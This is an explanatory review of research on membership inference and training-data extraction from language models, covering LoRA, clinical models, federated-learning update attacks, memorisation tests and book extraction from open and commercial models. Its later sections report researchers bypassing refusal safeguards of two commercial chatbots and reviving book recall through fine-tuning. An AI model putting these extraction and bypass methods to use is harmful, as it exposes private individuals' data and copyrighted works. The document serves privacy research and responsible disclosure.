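LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose shared inner dimension is called the rank. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A together contain about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Developers use LoRA mainly to save memory, but it also leaves less room to store individual texts.

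Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski compared the two methods on the same news articles, with LoRA at rank 16. The table gives the share of members that EZ-MIA identified at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL, 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% |

The reduction is large in every row, but it shrinks as the models grow. The reduction also depends on the data, since the same attack identified 46.7% of members when the researchers used LoRA to train Llama 2 on another news collection.

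Part of LoRA's protection may come from the model learning less. In tests by Chen, Du and colleagues on their synthetic lessons, attacks identified 14.6% of members after full fine-tuning, 7.4% with LoRA at rank 64 and 1.8% at rank 8. Perplexity rose from 3.49 to 3.77 and then 3.93, so the models that leaked least also predicted text worst. They cite other research which found that LoRA is not a robust defence when the models being compared are equally useful. A clinic that raised the rank to get better replies would probably lose some of that protection. LoRA also lacks the privacy guarantee that differentially private fine-tuning provides.

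Storing the frozen weights at lower precision, which saves more memory, has a less consistent effect. Lu and colleagues' best attack at rank 64 had an AUC of 0.813 with ordinary weights, 0.829 with 8-bit weights and 0.770 with 4-bit weights.

### Why one clinical model leaked so little

The best-known worry about fine-tuning concerns medical records, and the evidence on it seems to conflict. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) attacked Llemr, an existing model that answers questions about hospital patients, using 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 held-out pairs, all based on de-identified records. An attack using the plain loss had an AUC of 0.539 and identified 1.46% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, where guessing would identify 1%. Rewording the questions and answers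 first made almost no difference, so an attacker would not need the exact text to get this weak result.

Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026), in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, found much stronger leakage in models they fine-tuned on two public collections of clinical notes. Their attack, HT-MIA, takes the tokens to which the fine-tuned model assigns the lowest probabilities and counts how many are more probable than under the base model. The next table gives the AUC for each result, followed in brackets by the share of members identified at a 1% false-positive rate.

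| Target model and data | Plain loss | Attack with the highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llemr, hospital records | 0.539 (1.5%) | Min-K%++: 0.549 (1.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, synthetic clinical notes | 0.633 (2.3%) | HT-MIA: 0.735 (8.2%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, augmented clinical notes | 0.821 (31.5%) | HT-MIA: 0.866 (42.5%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical questions | 0.770 (4.2%) | In-context probing: 0.942 (17.2%) |

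The choice of attack explains some of the difference. Nemecek and colleagues had the version of Llemr from before fine-tuning, but none of their attacks used it. Llemr's average loss was 1.96 on members and 2.22 on non-members, which is a large gap given how low the AUC was. Some answers are harder to predict than others, and this probably hid much of the gap. Comparing the model with its earlier version might have corrected for that. The Llemr figures are therefore better read as a minimum for how well an attack could do than as a measure of the model's privacy.

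But the plain loss also did better on the other three targets, so those models had probably memorised more, regardless of the attack used. Jawad and colleagues trained their own targets, as did Lu and colleagues. Nemecek and colleagues tested a finished model without retraining it, so they could not determine which feature of Llemr's training or data limited the leakage. They also tested each question and answer separately. Someone with many records about the same patient could combine the scores, as an investigator can with a collection of books, and might learn more.

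### Recovering text from shared updates

Federated learning lets several participants, such as hospitals, fine-tune a model together without pooling their records. Each computes an update on its own data, and a server averages the updates and sends out the new model. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, showed that one participant can recover the others' sentences from that average. The attacker first subtracts its own update. In many models, the remaining changes to the input weights reveal which tokens the others used. The attacker assembles these into candidate sentences, computes the update each would have caused, and keeps those that match. It then subtracts the confirmed sentences, which makes those with weaker signals detectable, and repeats the process. When four other participants each contributed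 32 movie-review sentences, capped at 16 tokens, the attack recovered 100 of the 128 exactly and produced no false ones. It also recovered all 32 email passages, of up to 48 tokens each, from another average. The paper's headline figure is 80.2% of sentences recovered, from averages containing up to four times as many tokens as there are numbers in the model's representation of each token. Earlier attacks recovered no exact sentences from averages of that size. Recovery fell towards zero for much larger averages, and both recovery and precision fell for passages of 96 tokens. The full method also works only on models that run two main parts of each layer in parallel, such as Pythia and GPT-J. Adding random noise to the updates stopped the attack at every level tested, while clipping large updates had no effect. LoRA is not a reliable defence either, since Sami, Sen and Güler (2026), in *MineGrad*,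 describe how a malicious server can plant altered weights that make LoRA updates reveal participants' data.

### Texts the base model had already seen

All these membership tests are meant to detect whether a text was in the fine-tuning data, but the same text may also have been in the base model's pretraining data. This is likely for some of the public news and Wikipedia collections in the experiments, and less likely for a clinic's private letters. If a text was in both, the base model may already predict it well, so fine-tuning improves the prediction less. An attack that subtracts the base model's loss could then miss that text. If the text was only in the pretraining data, subtraction should largely cancel the effect of pretraining, but an attack that doesn't use the base model may wrongly classify the text as fine-tuning data.

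Lu and colleagues tested this last case by replacing some of their 500 medical non-members with Wikipedia passages from Pythia's pretraining data. In-context probing became only slightly less accurate. But a Wikipedia passage is not much like a medical answer, and the attack might do worse on medical answers that the base model had already seen. Fine-tuning can also restore a model's recall of books from pretraining, so text that a fine-tuned model reproduces need not have come from the fine-tuning data.

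## How is training text reconstructed, and when does a match count as evidence?

Every reconstruction attack raises similar doubts about where the model learned a text. An attacker who has none of the training text must first get the model to produce some, then work out what the output proves.

### Generating first and checking afterwards

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, researchers from Google, OpenAI and several universities attacked the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of public web pages but never released the dataset, so the researchers could not tailor their method to it.

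The researchers first generated 600,000 passages of 256 tokens, a third of them with each of three methods. The first method gave the model no prompt. The second also gave no prompt but made unlikely tokens more probable during the first 20 tokens to vary the openings. The third started each passage with 5 to 10 tokens from a web page. The researchers then ranked the passages by six membership scores, including perplexity, the zlib score and comparisons with smaller GPT-2 models.

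For each of the 18 combinations, they picked 100 passages from the top 1,000 and searched for them online. OpenAI then checked the passages against the training data. For three of the scores, the table shows how many of each 100 passages were memorised.

| Ranking score | No prompt | Varied openings | Openings from web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Comparison with the smallest GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
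| Zlib score | 59 | 46 | 67 |

Among all 1,800 candidates, the researchers found 604 different memorised passages. Many were news reports, error logs or licences, but 16 contained the contact details of private individuals. One included a person's full name, address, email address, phone number and fax number.

The yield is now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI trained GPT-2 for about 12 passes over its data, while developers now train on most text about once. OpenAI had also removed duplicate pages but not repetition within a page. One page listed links to Reddit posts, some of them many times. When the researchers prompted the models with the start of such a link and sampled 10,000 continuations, the largest GPT-2 produced every link that occurred at least 33 times, and the smallest produced none.

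### Do newer membership scores help?

The ranking step is a membership test, so a better test should improve the attack. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested this with GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model trained on the Pile. They gave the model the first half of 1,000 passages that each occurred once in the Pile. For each passage, they generated 20 candidate endings and used a score to choose one.

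Plain likelihood chose the exact ending for 50.8% of the passages. The best of ten other scores reached 51.0%, while Min-K%++ reached only 47.3%. The other scores probably add so little because all the candidates continue the same opening and are similarly hard to predict. The GPT-2 researchers had to compare unrelated passages, and correcting for difficulty made a large difference there.

Membership scores were more useful for judging whether the chosen ending was correct, since it was wrong about half the time. In a larger test of 15,000 passages, likelihood separated correct from incorrect choices with an AUC of 0.833. The best score, which compares the ending's probability with and without the opening, reached 0.875. At a 5% false-positive rate, it identified 45% of the correct choices, compared with 39% for likelihood. A word-counting classifier that did not use the model had an AUC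 of 0.642, so part of the separation came from the kind of text.

The benchmark's designers chose passages that were fairly easy to extract, so the success rate of about 50% is not typical of training data.

### The standard extraction test

Al Sahili and colleagues gave the model the real opening of each passage. Most measurements of extraction now do the same, usually as follows:

1. Take 100 tokens of training text and split them into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix.
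2. Give the model the prefix and let it choose the most probable next token 50 times. Researchers call this greedy decoding.
3. Count the passage as extracted if the output matches the suffix exactly.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues explain in *How much more extraction risk do we find* that researchers tend to accept an output as valid evidence of extraction only if it is at least 50 tokens long, or about 25 words of English.

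The tester needs a copy of the training text, so this method is more a way to measure memorisation than a realistic attack. The result depends heavily on the prompt. Researchers studying GPT-2 found 273 memorised passages by prompting it with a few words of web text, but could not reliably reproduce any of them from the same few words. When they supplied all the text that came before the memorised part, the model reproduced nearly all of the passages.

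*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) applied a version of the test to models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. It kept the 50-token suffix but varied the prefix length. The main sample of about 500,000 passages deliberately included many heavily repeated in the training data, so the percentages show trends but overstate how much of the Pile a model would reproduce.

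Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extracted passages by 19 percentage points. Larger models also predict unseen text better, which could have explained the increase, so the researchers gave the same prefixes to GPT-2 models, which OpenAI had trained on a different collection of text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Larger GPT-2 models did hardly any better than small ones, so better general prediction cannot explain the trend.

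The share of passages extracted also rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data, between 2 and 900 copies. Models sometimes reproduced passages that had only a few copies, so deduplication can reduce extraction but not rule it out.

With the largest model, 33% of passages were extractable from a 50-token prefix and 65% from a 450-token prefix. *Shared Path* (2025) reports that longer prompts also extract more text from multilingual models, although the largest of its mT5 models memorised less than expected for its size. That study asked for only 15 tokens of output, and a model can more easily match a short passage than a long one without having memorised it.

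Fine-tuned models may memorise text after very little repetition. Al Sahili and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune two small models on emails from the energy company Enron, and prompted them with the text before a phone number. A Llama model with about a billion parameters completed 33.5% of the numbers from emails that appeared once in the fine-tuning data, and 73.6% from emails that appeared five times. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the figures were 44.8% and 94.4%.

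A model is unlikely to produce a correct phone number by chance, but it may not have learned the number from the email under test. The same sender may have given it in other emails, and the base models' training data may have included the Enron collection, which is public. Running the same prompts on the base models would have shown how many of the numbers they could already produce.

### Counting tries instead of taking one answer

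Greedy decoding produces one output, so the test can only pass or fail. In an example from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 receives 50 tokens from *The Great Gatsby*. Its greedy continuation matches the book except for an ellipsis where the book has a full stop, so it fails the standard test. But the exact text has a probability of 0.143, so a user sampling replies in the ordinary way would get it about one time in seven.

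*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore proposes measuring the probability itself. The tester multiplies the probabilities of the 50 suffix tokens, each computed given the true text before it. One run of the model over the whole passage gives all 50 probabilities, so the tester doesn't have to generate any text.

The number of tries an attacker needs follows from this probability. If one try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore:

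chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Solving for n, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does, gives the number of tries needed to reach a chosen chance of success:

n = log(1 − chosen chance) / log(1 − p)

Suppose the probability p of success on each try is 0.01 and the attacker wants a 95% chance of at least one success. Then n = log(0.05) / log(0.99) = −2.996 / −0.01005, or about 298.1, so the attacker needs 299 tries. A hundred tries would produce at least one success only 63% of the time, even though the average number of successes in a hundred tries is one.

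| Probability per try | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 0.143 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |

Researchers often count a passage as extractable if p is at least 0.001. This is a demanding threshold for a 50-token suffix, because the geometric mean of its token probabilities must be at least about 0.87.

A clinic patient whose letter has p = 0.01 is still at some risk, because an attacker can automate 300 queries. The attacker must then work out which of the 300 replies is real. A membership score can help, within the limits that Al Sahili and colleagues found.

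### Including near-copies

An exact match is also a strict requirement, as the ellipsis in the *Gatsby* example shows. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues count any ending that differs from the original by at most five edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. They want to know the total probability of all such endings.

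Nobody can add these up one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace up to two tokens in a 50-token suffix. Sampling is also expensive, since a reliable estimate of a total near 0.001 takes about 100,000 replies for each passage. The researchers instead search for the most probable endings:

1. Extend the true prefix by each of the 40 most probable next tokens, and keep the 20 most probable results.
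2. Extend each of those 20 by its own 40 most probable next tokens. Keep the best 20 of the 800 results, and repeat until the last token.
3. At the last token, keep all 800 endings. Discard those more than five edits from the original and add up the probabilities of the rest.

The search takes about as much compute as generating 20 replies. It may miss some near-copies, so the total probability it finds is a lower bound. For the *Gatsby* passage, the total was 0.716, five times the probability of the exact text.

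The table shows what share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages in the training data of OLMo 2 32B counted as extracted under each definition.

| Method | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The standard test found less than a quarter of what the broadest definition did. The researchers ran the same procedure on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from after the training data ended, and the rates stayed close to zero, so accepting near-copies did not noticeably increase false matches.

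How much a near-copy matters depends on the text. In the *Gatsby* tests, many of the edits were trivial, such as a space after a dash, and would hardly matter to a novelist. But a PIN with one wrong digit is much less useful to an attacker than the correct PIN.

### Correcting partly memorised text

Sampling and beam search follow the model's own probabilities. *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (Chen and Shokri, 2026) proposes membership decoding, which applies a membership test to every token as the text is generated. It is meant for passages where the model would get most tokens right but gives a more common word a higher probability than the correct one in one or two places.

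At each step, the attacker takes the 20 most probable next tokens and compares their probabilities under the target model with those under a reference model. With the setting that Chen and Shokri used, the score is:

token score = p(target) / [0.75 × p(reference) + 0.25]

The attacker repeatedly adds the token with the highest score. Suppose the text so far is "Tuesdays are hard since I started at the" (the probabilities in this example are invented).

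| Next word | Target model | Reference model | Plain ratio | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| office | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.68 |
| bakery | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 | 1.17 |
| turbine | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.004 |

Greedy decoding would produce "office". The token score is highest for "bakery", because the target model gives it a much higher probability than the reference model does. A plain ratio of the two probabilities would be highest for "turbine", which is very unlikely under both models. Adding 0.25 to the denominator prevents this. In the experiments, the plain ratio recovered almost nothing.

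Chen and Shokri tested membership decoding on Pythia models with seven kinds of text from the Pile. They gave the model everything except the last ten tokens of each passage, then grouped the passages by how many of those ten tokens were not the model's first choice. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, 10.5% of passages had no such tokens and 8.2% had exactly one. Greedy decoding always picks the model's first choice, so it cannot complete the passages with one such token. Membership decoding completed 9.1% of them on average, but only 0.2% of the passages with two.

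The method also failed on some passages that greedy decoding would have completed, getting only 87.1% of the first group right. By a rough calculation from these averages, it lost about 1.4% of all passages and gained about 0.8%. An attacker would therefore do better to use both methods than to replace greedy decoding.

Chen and Shokri describe the remaining 89.5% of passages as partially memorised, but their experiment can't establish this, because a capable model's first choice of token is often right even on text it has never seen, and they did not run the test on such text. The suffixes were only ten tokens long, but the method does not depend on short outputs. In a separate test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, lengthening the suffix to 50 tokens hardly changed the success rate on passages with a single wrong token.

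### Completing text that was not in the training data

A model can output a given text without having memorised it. The simplest case is a prompt that contains the text and asks the model to repeat it. The researchers who extracted training data from GPT-2 noticed that their definition of extraction would count this as a success, so they used short prompts.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, found that one test for memorisation can count a sentence as memorised even when it could not have been in the training data. An earlier study had used a computer search to find prompts that make a model produce a chosen sentence, and had counted the sentence as memorised if the prompt was shorter than the sentence. By this test, Llama 2 13B has memorised a famous line by the ice-hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also a remark that the basketball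 player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training ended.

The standard test is less likely to mislead because the prompt contains only the text before the passage. But Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that it can still mislead. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents.

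Next, they deleted every exact occurrence of these 50-token passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. When the researchers also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%.

Every completion in a random sample of those that survived had near-duplicates in the training data. For example, a famous quotation may appear on several pages with different punctuation, so a search for the exact string removes only some of the copies. After the stricter deletion, the surviving completions mostly continued a pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the first deletion experiment with OLMo 2 1B and reports that software licences and other boilerplate were common among the passages the model could complete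 before any deletion.

Liu and colleagues also deliberately made models reproduce a text without including any long stretch of it in the training data. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a *New York Times* article, and created up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half of the tokens in each copy with random ones, at different positions each time. Even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the original word for word after fine-tuning on these copies. A developer could search this training data for long matching strings and truthfully report finding none.

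Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reject the conclusion that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation. They argue that a near-duplicate should count as a member because the model has trained on its content. They call a text a non-member only if the training data contain nothing within a chosen edit distance of it. By that definition, most of the completions that Liu and colleagues found after exact deletion are ordinary memorisation. The definition does not explain the completions that continue a pattern, but testing the model on similar patterns that were certainly not in its training data would show that it completes those too, as any capable model would.

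The two groups therefore disagree mainly about what counts as a member. The broader definition makes more sense for memorisation, since changing a comma does not make a passage new to the model. But it limits what a novelist can conclude when a model reproduces a paragraph of her book, since the model may have learned the paragraph from a quotation in a review.

### Setting a threshold with non-members

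The remaining problem is how improbable a match must be before predictability ceases to be a plausible explanation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues answer it with a matched comparison:

1. Fix the whole procedure in advance, including the model, the length of the prompts and the score. The score can be the probability of the suffix given its prefix.
2. Collect N texts that the model cannot have trained on. They should resemble the suspect texts in source, format and length.
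3. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate, α.
4. Score the N non-members and rank them from highest to lowest. Compute K = α × (N + 1), rounded down. The threshold is the K-th highest score.
5. Score the suspect text in the same way. Claim that the model has memorised it only if its score is above the threshold.

Suppose an investigator has 999 non-members and accepts a false-positive rate of 1%. Then K is 10, and the threshold is the tenth-highest non-member score. If the suspect text were another non-member of the same kind, its score would be equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it would have a 1% chance of landing in the top 10. This holds for any distribution of scores, so the investigator does not need to assume a bell curve or train another model.

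The number of non-members limits how strict the test can be. With 999 of them, the lowest possible false-positive rate is 1 in 1,000. With 99, it is 1 in 100, and an investigator who demanded a stricter rate could never make a claim.

The comparison also rules out matches that occur only because the prompt asks the model to repeat a text. When the researchers told the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 training texts and 3,000 non-member texts, it reproduced both groups equally often. Matches on the non-member texts raise the threshold so high that no training text can pass it.

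A text that fails the test may still have been in the training data, since the model may not have memorised it or may output it only in response to a different prompt. The guarantee applies to each non-member separately, so when members are rare, most claims of membership can still be false, as with any other membership test.

The threshold's accuracy depends on how closely the members and non-members match. In their main experiment, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used Wikipedia entries from 2021 to 2023 as members and entries from 2024 as non-members. A similar date difference made WikiMIA misleading, although the gap here is much smaller. If newer entries are harder to predict for reasons unrelated to training, the threshold will be somewhat too low. The researchers acknowledge that a perfect match is rarely possible.

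### Why ten tokens are too few

The experiment prompted OLMo 2 32B with a 50-token prefix from each of 5,000 passages per group, using greedy decoding. The table shows the share of members that the model completed exactly, alongside the false-positive floor, the rate at which the same test would flag non-members.

| Length of suffix | Members completed | False-positive floor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
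| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 5.70 points |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | About 0.04% | 0.70 points |

With ten-token suffixes, the match rate for non-members is 24% of the 7.54% rate for members, so predictability could account for about a quarter of the matches on training text. A researcher who tested only training text would have attributed all of those matches to memorisation. The comparison can't be used to identify which matches are false.

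The 50-token floor comes from a single non-member that the model completed. The researchers found that its text was in the training data after all, so the true floor is even closer to zero. A date difference of a year or so is unlikely to matter much, because the model almost never completes 50 tokens of unseen text either way.

Long suffixes revealed more memorisation than short ones when both tests had the same false-positive rate. The researchers used probabilities instead of greedy decoding to hold both tests to a rate of about 0.1%. The share of members above that floor was then 2.64% with 50-token suffixes and 1.06% with ten-token ones. The table shows a larger difference at ten tokens, but greedy decoding fixes the false-positive floor at a different level for each length, so the differences aren't directly comparable.

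A model can often predict the next ten tokens of text it has not seen. In one comparison, a ten-token suffix needed a probability above 0.95 to count as evidence of membership, because some passages outside the training data scored nearly that high. A 50-token suffix needed only 0.0000089, because few passages stay predictable for 50 tokens in a row unless the model has memorised them.

### Memorised but out of reach

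An author usually cares about one particular book, which is not a random sample, so Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues adapted the comparison. They took four books from Books3, a collection in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1, and paired each with a newer book by the same author that came out after training ended. They scored every 50-token stretch of both books, using the 50 tokens before it as the prompt. They then used the highest score in the newer book as the threshold for the older one.

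A newer book may quote older texts that the model has memorised. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the newer book paired with *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The researchers removed such quotations from the newer books before setting the threshold, but not from the older ones. Quotations in an older book can therefore add to its total, even if the model learned them elsewhere.

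The thresholds for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Probabilities this small can still be evidence because each is the product of 50 token probabilities. A product of 10⁻²¹ corresponds to a typical probability of 0.38 per token, and no 50-token stretch of the author's own new prose had a probability above 10⁻²¹.

The table gives the share of each book that lies in at least one stretch above the threshold. The last column uses a threshold 100,000 times higher.

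| Book | Above the threshold | Above a threshold 100,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

The results do not depend much on the exact threshold. This is reassuring because a single newer book provides only one maximum and no false-positive rate. Only one stretch of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, passed the threshold, even though that book was also in the training data. The lack of a match is therefore weak evidence that a developer did not use a book.

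A passage just above the threshold is memorised, but in practice nobody could extract it by sampling. If each try has a 10⁻²¹ probability of producing the passage, an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95% chance of success, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries per second. The researchers therefore propose calling a passage extractable only if it passes the matched comparison and an attacker could obtain it with a realistic number of queries.

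With 100,000 queries per passage, for example, a passage needs a probability of at least 0.00003 to have a 95% chance of being extracted. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* meets that condition word for word, compared with the 68.5% that is memorised. Allowing up to five edits raises the extractable share to 18.7%.

The 68.5% figure is relevant to whether the model has encoded the book, and the 12.3% figure to how much of the book someone could extract by repeated sampling. Even the lower figure assumes that the person already has the book, because every query begins with the 50 tokens that come before the passage.

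## How much training text has been recovered from released models?

The results for four books in one Llama model do not show how typical that model and those books are. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 books from Books3 on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Half of the books were a random sample. The other half included popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta.

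### Two hundred books in open models

The researchers took overlapping 50-token stretches from each book and, as in the four-book study, scored each stretch by its probability given the 50 tokens before it. A book's coverage is the share of its text in stretches whose probability meets a threshold, usually 0.1%.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but memorisation varied widely between books. Most of the 200 books tested had extraction coverage below 2%, though many had more than 10%, and George Orwell's *1984* could be extracted in pieces from beginning to end.

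The table shows coverage at two minimum probabilities for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
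| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both novels, so a book's presence in the training data does not determine how much of it a model memorises. Popular books tend to have higher coverage, probably because other websites quote them. Coverage also varies between models of similar size. For *The Alchemist*, it was 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B, 3.9% in DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% in Qwen 2.5 72B. Among Llama models of similar size, newer versions usually memorised more than older ones. Cooper and colleagues attribute these differences to training choices, such as how thoroughly a developer removes duplicates, but their experiments do not isolate the effect of any one choice.

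Coverage also depends on how much of the book the tester supplies. Llama 3.1 70B had about 12.5% coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The standard setting can therefore miss a lot of memorised text.

False matches are a smaller concern. The researchers ran the same procedure on a novel published in 2025, after the Llama models' training data ended. Of its roughly 62,000 stretches of text, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations reached a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, which is itself far below the 0.1% threshold. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books. It could complete only widely copied quotations in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

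The sliding window gives the model new text from the book at every step. In a separate test, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, then used its own output as the prompt for each further step. They searched for the most probable continuation instead of sampling, so the result is repeatable. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, and they inserted the next chapter heading when it did. The output was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1, and most of the differences were in formatting. They call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

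### Code that works the same but reads differently

A word-for-word comparison can miss copied computer code, because a program can do the same job with different variable names and a different structure. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tested four open models for this kind of copying. They gave each model the first line of a function from its training data and the code before it, and let the model write the rest. An AI coding agent then ran the original and the new version on about ten inputs.

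The researchers counted a function as memorised if the two versions behaved identically on at least 80% of the inputs, their wording differed substantially, and a version of the model from before the relevant training stage failed the same test. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions qualified, depending on the model and data. These rates do not apply to code in general, because the researchers had selected functions with meaningful logic, such as hard-coded business rules. The later version of each model had also trained on much other code, so some matches may reflect greater programming skill rather than memorisation.

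### Commercial chat models

Extraction from a commercial service is harder because developers train chat models to decline requests for long copyrighted passages, some add filters that block such output, and outsiders often cannot see token probabilities. These obstacles have not prevented extraction entirely. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an early case from 2023, in which Milad Nasr and colleagues recovered training text from ChatGPT with prompts unrelated to that text. OpenAI had not published its training data, so Nasr's team counted an output only if at least 50 tokens exactly matched text in a large collection that developers had probably used. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters, or a few pages.

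Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 whole books from four commercial models. Eleven of the books were still under copyright in the United States. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue, and if the reply roughly matched the book's text, they kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

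To score the output, they counted only nearly word-for-word passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book, then divided their total length by the length of the book. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and the cost of the repeated requests to continue.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
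| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most experiments with copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, and none of the models continued the opening of *The Duchess War*, a romance novel by Courtney Milan, closely enough for the researchers to proceed. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but because the book is long, that came to about 3,700 words.

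The models also wrote passages that followed a book's plot and used its characters' names without reproducing its wording. GPT-4.1 did this with *A Game of Thrones* and correctly received a score of zero. As a further check, the researchers tested the four models on a novel published on 31 July 2025, too late for any of them to have trained on it, and none could continue its opening.

Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings separately for each model, bypassed safeguards on only two, and mostly reported the most successful run, so they do not rank the models. Changing two settings that discourage repetition greatly affected how much of the Harry Potter novel they recovered from Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1's score of 4.0% is low partly because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after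 refusals, so the 4.0% is a poor measure of how much of the book GPT-4.1 had memorised.

The researchers notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. All but xAI acknowledged the notice. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat product. On 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The percentages were measured on particular versions from 2025 and can't be assumed to hold for the models that companies offer in late 2026.

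### Can fine-tuning revive recall of books?

Training a model to refuse may leave memorised text in its weights, and further training can make that text accessible again. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to write book passages from plot summaries. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books absent from the fine-tuning data, and sampled 100 replies to each summary. In one set of experiments, they fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested the models on books by 32 other authors.

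GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row before fine-tuning, but the longest exact passage from the fine-tuned models exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's, while synthetic stories worked much less well. Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on real novels reactivates memorised text because the models' pretraining data probably included those novels.

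The paper's best-known result is that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. This is also a measure of coverage, but a much looser one than in the study of 200 books. A word counts as covered if it is part of any run of five or more words that appears in both the book and at least one of the thousands of replies.

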